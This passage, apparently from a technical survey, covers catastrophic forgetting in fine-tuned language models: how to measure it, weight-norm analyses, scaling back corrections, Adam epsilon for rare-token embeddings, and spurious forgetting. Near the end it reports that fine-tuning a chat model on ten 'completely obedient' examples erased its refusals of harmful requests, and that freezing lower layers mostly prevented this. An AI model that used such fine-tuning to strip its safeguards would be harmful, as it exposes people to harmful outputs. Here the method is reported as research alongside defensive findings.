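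Pythia and OLMo have public pretraining data, but for most open models the developer needs a substitute. Han and colleagues used public English, code and maths text for models with closed data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Benchmarks and loss can give different results, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' instruction tuning, so it is safer to use both. The two measures agreed fairly well when Han and colleagues tested a remedy for forgetting on two Pythia models. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the remedy removed 49 percent of the forgetting by either measure. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it removed 74 percent by loss and 84 percent by benchmark score.

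The pretrained model can also write the test text itself. If it draws each token from its own unadjusted probabilities $\pi_0$, the expected rise in loss per token is exactly the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Here $\pi$ gives the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and the divergence is averaged over the contexts in the text. The divergence is never negative, so it counts every change in the predictions, including improvements, as forgetting. Generated text may also miss much of what the model knows. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had a model generate 24,000 examples of an old question-answering task. Fewer than 20 percent remained after they removed duplicates, badly formatted examples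 and examples that did not match the real data.

When comparing several base models, it helps to record the final loss as well as the rise. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on Python code and found that the models ended with very similar losses on pretraining text, largely regardless of their losses before fine-tuning. A model that started with a lower loss can therefore show more forgetting and still end up equally good at the old task. If the models use different tokenizers, their losses should be compared per byte of text rather than per token, because their tokens differ in length.

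### Norms and output shifts in each layer

One can find where a rise in loss comes from by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones, matrix by matrix, and computing the max, spectral and Frobenius norms of each difference. Dividing each norm by the same norm of the pretrained matrix makes layers easier to compare.

The precision of the weights can distort these figures. Many models are trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that Adam changes by 0.00001 rounds back to its old value unless the software also keeps a more precise copy. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this rounding explains why reinforcement learning appeared to change only a small share of the weights. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

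The next step is to measure each correction's effect on old inputs by running the pretrained model on the old text, recording the vector $x$ that enters each matrix, and computing $\|\Delta x\|_2$, ideally as a fraction of $\|W_0x\|_2$. In the one-layer model of Qu and colleagues, the damage is exactly half the square of $\|\Delta x\|_2$. The ratio of $\|\Delta x\|_2$ to $\|\Delta\|_2\|x\|_2$ is the fraction of the worst case that the correction reaches. It is 0.29 for Muon's correction in the running example and the old input $(1,-1,0)$. A layer with a large norm and a small ratio is less likely to be causing the forgetting than you would expect from its norm alone.

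This measurement leaves out the changes that arrive from earlier layers. For a stack of $L$ linear layers that each add their output to their input, Zheng and colleagues derive a bound on the combined shift in the final output, which holds to first order:

$$\text{shift} \lesssim L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X_0\|,$$

where $X_0$ is the input to the stack, $\delta$ limits the norm of each pretrained matrix, and $\varepsilon$ limits the norm of each correction. Thirty-two small corrections can thus move the output at least 32 times as far as one.

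Comparing the two models' activations captures this accumulation. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, ran the 28-layer model Qwen3-0.6B on 512 held-out samples with and without its LoRA adapters. Early in fine-tuning, the first layer whose activations differed by more than 20 percent in Frobenius norm was around layer 28. By the end of training, it was around layer 16.

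### Scaling down a finished correction

A developer can also apply only a fraction $\alpha$ of the correction, giving weights $W_0 + \alpha\Delta$. This requires no further training, and it tests whether the second-order model describes the forgetting. If the old-task gradient is zero at $W_0$ and the curvature is constant between $W_0$ and $W_0 + \Delta$, forgetting is proportional to $\alpha^2$, so half the correction should cause a quarter of the forgetting.

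Suppose the full correction raises the old-task loss by 0.24, from 2.50 to 2.74. The table shows four possible results at smaller scales.

| Rise at half size | Rise at quarter size | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.015 | The second-order model fits |
| 0.09 | 0.0375 | The old-task loss also has an upward slope at the pretrained weights |
| 0.03 | 0.004 | The curvature increases along the correction |
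| 0.18 | 0.105 | Most of the damage occurs early and then levels off |

If the measured rise is $f(\alpha) = a\alpha + b\alpha^2$, with slope $a$ and curvature term $b$, then $a = 4f(\tfrac12) - f(1)$ and $b = 2f(1) - 4f(\tfrac12)$. In the second row, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.12. A slope can mean that pretraining stopped before reaching a minimum, or that the substitute text differs from the pretraining data. Text sampled from the original model has no slope on average, because the expected rise is then the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, which is smallest when the two are the same.

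The quarter-size measurement is needed because the other two cannot identify the cause on their own. In the third row, the first two rises would also fit a downward slope of 0.12 with a curvature term of 0.36, but the loss would then fall by 0.0075 at quarter size. In the fourth row, the curvature at the pretrained weights would overestimate the damage from the full correction. The test works for loss but not for accuracy, because accuracy can stay flat and then drop suddenly.

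If the second-order model fits, the developer can also use it to choose how much of the correction to keep. To limit the rise to 0.10, the developer would set $\alpha$ to $\sqrt{0.10/0.24}$, or about 0.645. In the one-layer model, this would preserve 87 percent of the improvement on the new example. With LoRA, the developer should multiply only one of the matrices $B$ and $A$ by $\alpha$.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of scaling on a model fine-tuned to recognize the species in one bird dataset. Halving the correction raised accuracy on a different bird dataset from 71.6 to 82.3 percent, while accuracy on the target dataset went from 91.1 to 91.5 percent. A second fine-tuned model improved from 76.0 to 82.0 percent on the other dataset, again without losing accuracy on the target. The second half of the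 correction had therefore caused forgetting without improving accuracy on the target.

*OPDArena* (2026) gives a fuller picture than a two-scale test by using nine scales from 0 to 2, where 2 doubles the correction and should quadruple the forgetting. Very large corrections may not follow this pattern. In *Task Vector Descent* (2026), maths accuracy varied smoothly between a 1.7-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned versions, even after long training. But the path from the Qwen2.5 base models to Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more additional training, was not well behaved.

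### Learned and random updates of the same norm

Koubbi and colleagues added random matrices of rank 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B and measured the loss on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. The loss stayed low until the Frobenius norm of the added matrices passed a threshold, and the rank made no difference. When they trained LoRA adapters instead, forgetting did depend on the rank. They conclude that training moves adapters in harmful directions, so learned updates can cause more forgetting than random ones with the same Frobenius norm.

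This conclusion is an inference, because one experiment varied the norm of random updates and the other followed learned updates during training. A direct test would scale a learned and a random update to the same norm and compare the losses. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses such matched comparisons between trained robot adapters to separate an update's direction from its size. The inference is plausible because, in Peng and colleagues' networks, the curvature along real updates was about a thousand times that along random ones.

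The second-order model also explains why rank does not matter for random updates. A Gaussian matrix of any rank has no preferred direction, so it raises the original task's loss on average by half its squared Frobenius norm times the average curvature. This argument does not apply to trained updates, because training moves the weights in particular directions.

Koubbi and colleagues' theory shows how direction can matter at a fixed norm. They model tokens as particles that move from layer to layer under a single attention matrix $V$. In the simplest case, all tokens end up pointing along the leading eigenvector of $V$, and they treat a change in that endpoint as a proxy for forgetting. Suppose $V$ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and consider two updates with Frobenius norm 1:

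$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0.71\\0.71&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first only strengthens the leading direction, so the tokens end up in the same place. The second rotates the leading direction by about 18 degrees. A larger gap between the eigenvalues would make the rotation smaller.

One test of whether real adapters interfere with leading directions measures how much of each pretrained value matrix's leading input direction lies in the adapter's input space. A random adapter scores 1 on average, and the trained adapters consistently scored higher. But the score does not show whether an update strengthens the leading direction or rotates it. In the example, the harmless update scores 2 and the harmful one scores 1.

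This is consistent with the upper bounds, which are the same for every update of a given norm. Random updates tend to stay far below these bounds, and learned updates come closer to them.

Updates with the same norm can also do more damage to some checkpoints than to others. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* proves this for a two-layer linear network and sufficiently strong random noise. Past some point in pretraining, the loss after adding noise of a fixed size rises steadily from one checkpoint to the next.

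### Output embeddings of rarely seen tokens

The last matrix of a language model has one row for each token in the vocabulary, called its output embedding. The score of token $t$ is the product of its row $w_t$ and the final hidden state $h$. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for the row is

$$(p_t - 1)\,h \;\text{ if } t = y, \qquad p_t\,h \;\text{ otherwise,}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to $t$. A token that never occurs in the new data receives only the second kind of gradient. At every position, training pushes its score down slightly. Plain gradient descent would hardly move a row whose probability is one in a million. Adam moves it by almost the full learning rate at each step, as long as the gradient keeps the same sign.

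Han and colleagues tested whether this drift causes forgetting. They trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the rise in loss on English and code, then repeated the training with different groups of weights frozen. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting in five models, without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed at most 12 percent.

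Freezing is unnecessary, because Adam already contains a constant that can slow these rows. Ignoring the running average in the numerator, Adam multiplies a full step by

$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat V}}{\sqrt{\hat V} + \epsilon},$$

where $\sqrt{\hat V}$ is the typical gradient size of the weight. At the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, a weight with $\sqrt{\hat V} = 5\times10^{-8}$ takes 83 percent of a full step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it takes 0.05 percent. Han and colleagues made this change for the output matrix only. The next table shows the results for Korean, with forgetting as the average rise in loss on the old text.

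| Model | Forgetting, default $\epsilon$ | Forgetting, raised $\epsilon$ | Reduction | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
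| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

The result for Pythia-410M is less reliable than the others. With six random seeds instead of three, the reduction was 32.7 percent and the model learned 7 percent less. The method also failed on the smallest model, Pythia-160M, at a learning rate so high that the old-task loss rose by more than 3.

The benefit depends on how different the new vocabulary is. The same change removed 30 to 43 percent of the forgetting after instruction tuning on Korean conversations, but only 6 to 15 percent on English ones, because most of that forgetting came from the body of the network. Developers can estimate the risk before training by calculating the share of tokens in the old text that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia, this share was 34 percent when the new data was maths, 56 percent for code and 63 percent for Korean, and forgetting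 increased in the same order. The share was much less useful for predicting differences between base models. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that forgetting was largely independent of the output matrix's effective rank before fine-tuning, which measures how evenly its singular values are spread.

Limiting the total size of the update was much less efficient than raising $\epsilon$. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights removed 64 percent of the forgetting but also 15 percent of the learning. In the same set of experiments, raising $\epsilon$ removed 70 percent of the forgetting without reducing learning.

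Even so, norms are informative here if computed for the right rows. In three models trained on Korean, the rows of absent tokens moved 2.5 to 3.9 times as far as those of frequent tokens, with 66 to 81 percent of their squared movement along a single shared direction. A norm for the whole model would hide this pattern. The finding is consistent with the upper bounds, since raising $\epsilon$ shrinks part of the correction, but it shows that the bounds are loose, because they treat a given amount of movement as equally dangerous wherever it occurs.

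Norms do not show which part of a finished correction to remove. When Han and colleagues removed the shared direction after training, forgetting hardly changed, but the models lost between 8 and 134 percent of what they had learned. A loss above 100 percent means the model ended up worse on Korean than before training. Removing the smaller remainder instead multiplied forgetting by 1.6 to 2.4. They conclude that the remainder compensates for the drift.

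Such compensation can occur even in the second-order model. Suppose changes $a$ and $b$ to two weights raise the old-task loss by $50(a+b)^2$. The correction $(0.1, -0.09)$ then raises it by 0.005. Resetting the second weight makes the correction smaller but raises the loss by 0.5. Halving both changes preserves the cancellation and cuts the increase from 0.005 to 0.00125, so scaling the whole correction is safer than editing parts of it.

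The output matrix also matters for LoRA, which normally leaves it frozen. When Han and colleagues trained it along with the adapter, at ten times the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, forgetting on Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 0.12 to 2.82. Raising $\epsilon$ reduced it to 0.25. Their explanation requires an optimizer that rescales each weight separately, so they consider Muon outside its scope. But developers who use Muon usually train the final layer with AdamW, so the same drift could occur there.

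### Change in outputs as a predictor

Two models can have very different weights but nearly the same outputs. For example, adding the same vector to every output embedding shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, however long the vector is. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore asked whether the change in outputs predicts forgetting better than the change in weights does.

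In one experiment, researchers first trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many output distributions solved the task equally well. Some runs used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and others used supervised fine-tuning on labels from one arbitrarily chosen correct distribution.

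Suppose the pretrained network, given an image of a 4, assigns 50 percent probability to "4", 30 percent to "0" and 20 percent to "7". One fine-tuned network changes these to 61, 37 and 2 percent, and another changes them to 2, 96 and 2 percent. Both assign 98 percent to even labels, but the KL divergence from the pretrained network is 0.30 for the first and 1.72 for the second.

For each candidate predictor, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting across the runs. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

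| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, pretrained to fine-tuned, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information from the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, 2-norm | 0.55 |
| Weight change, 1-norm | 0.34 |

The list does not include the max norm. The Fisher-weighted measure did no better than the spectral norm, even though it uses old data and resembles the second-order estimate. This could be because the corrections were too large for the estimate or because the weighting ignored interactions between weights.

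An $R^2$ of 0.58 is consistent with the upper bounds, because forgetting can vary widely below them. Shenfeld and colleagues also found forgetting after small weight changes, but this would contradict a bound only if the rise in loss exceeded it.

The one-layer damage formulas, which combine the residual with the overlap between old and new inputs, suggest why KL worked so well. All the runs used the same images, so the overlap was probably similar, while the choice of labels changed how far the outputs moved. KL on the new task measures that movement but not the overlap. It therefore cannot distinguish SignGD from Muon in the running example, where the two can produce identical outputs on the new input and still do different damage to an old one.

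Further experiments support the view that the learned outputs matter more than the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels with the lowest KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the two methods in language models on maths, science questions and tool use, and reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same new-task accuracy. KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

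Later tests across more varied data found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a linear fit. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one training dataset but often a negative one on another, although each correlation used only six runs.

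KL on the old task gives a firmer guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the change in the average old-task score is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $B$ limits the range of scores, $H$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. For scores between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the drop to 0.07. At 0.01, the limit is 0.71, so this bound can be loose too. The paper adds that keeping KL low on the new task prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old data.

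### Lower scores without lost knowledge

Old-task scores can also fall when the model still has the knowledge it needs. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about those people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

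To test whether the facts were gone, they briefly fine-tuned checkpoints from this training on half of the old questions, then tested each on the other half, which asked for facts that the retraining had not covered. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96 percent for the final one. The model had therefore kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to use them in its answers.

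This result does not contradict the upper bounds, because they limit how much the old-task loss can rise, not how easily further training could reverse that rise. The timing also suggests that update size mattered. With AdamW, the collapse came after about 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, 600 steps at 0.000001 and 1,000 steps at 0.0000005. If the rates had barely decayed by then, the learning rates summed over the steps before each collapse came to between 0.0005 and 0.001. With SGD, the sum was 0.3 at both rates that led to a collapse.

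Safety training can fail in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100 percent to zero. Training it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised that share to about 99 percent. This recovery is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than the experiment with invented people, because ten refusals might teach any model to refuse. A stronger test would train a model without safety training on the same ten refusals and check that the recovered model still answers harmless requests.

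A developer who finds a large drop in old-task scores can run the same kind of recovery test, using separate old examples for retraining and testing. If the scores return quickly, a small amount of old data may be enough to repair the model. Subtracting a fraction of the early updates worked less well in the experiment with invented people. When Zheng and colleagues required at least 99 percent accuracy on the new questions, this method raised old-task accuracy only from 11 to 23 percent.

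Freezing the lower layers during training raised it to 44 percent, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 percent. In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom six layers reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the obedience training from 99.8 to 1.2 percent, while freezing only three left that share at 80 percent. Freezing layers did not help in Han and colleagues' Korean experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where freezing the bottom six slightly increased forgetting and reduced learning by 11 percent.
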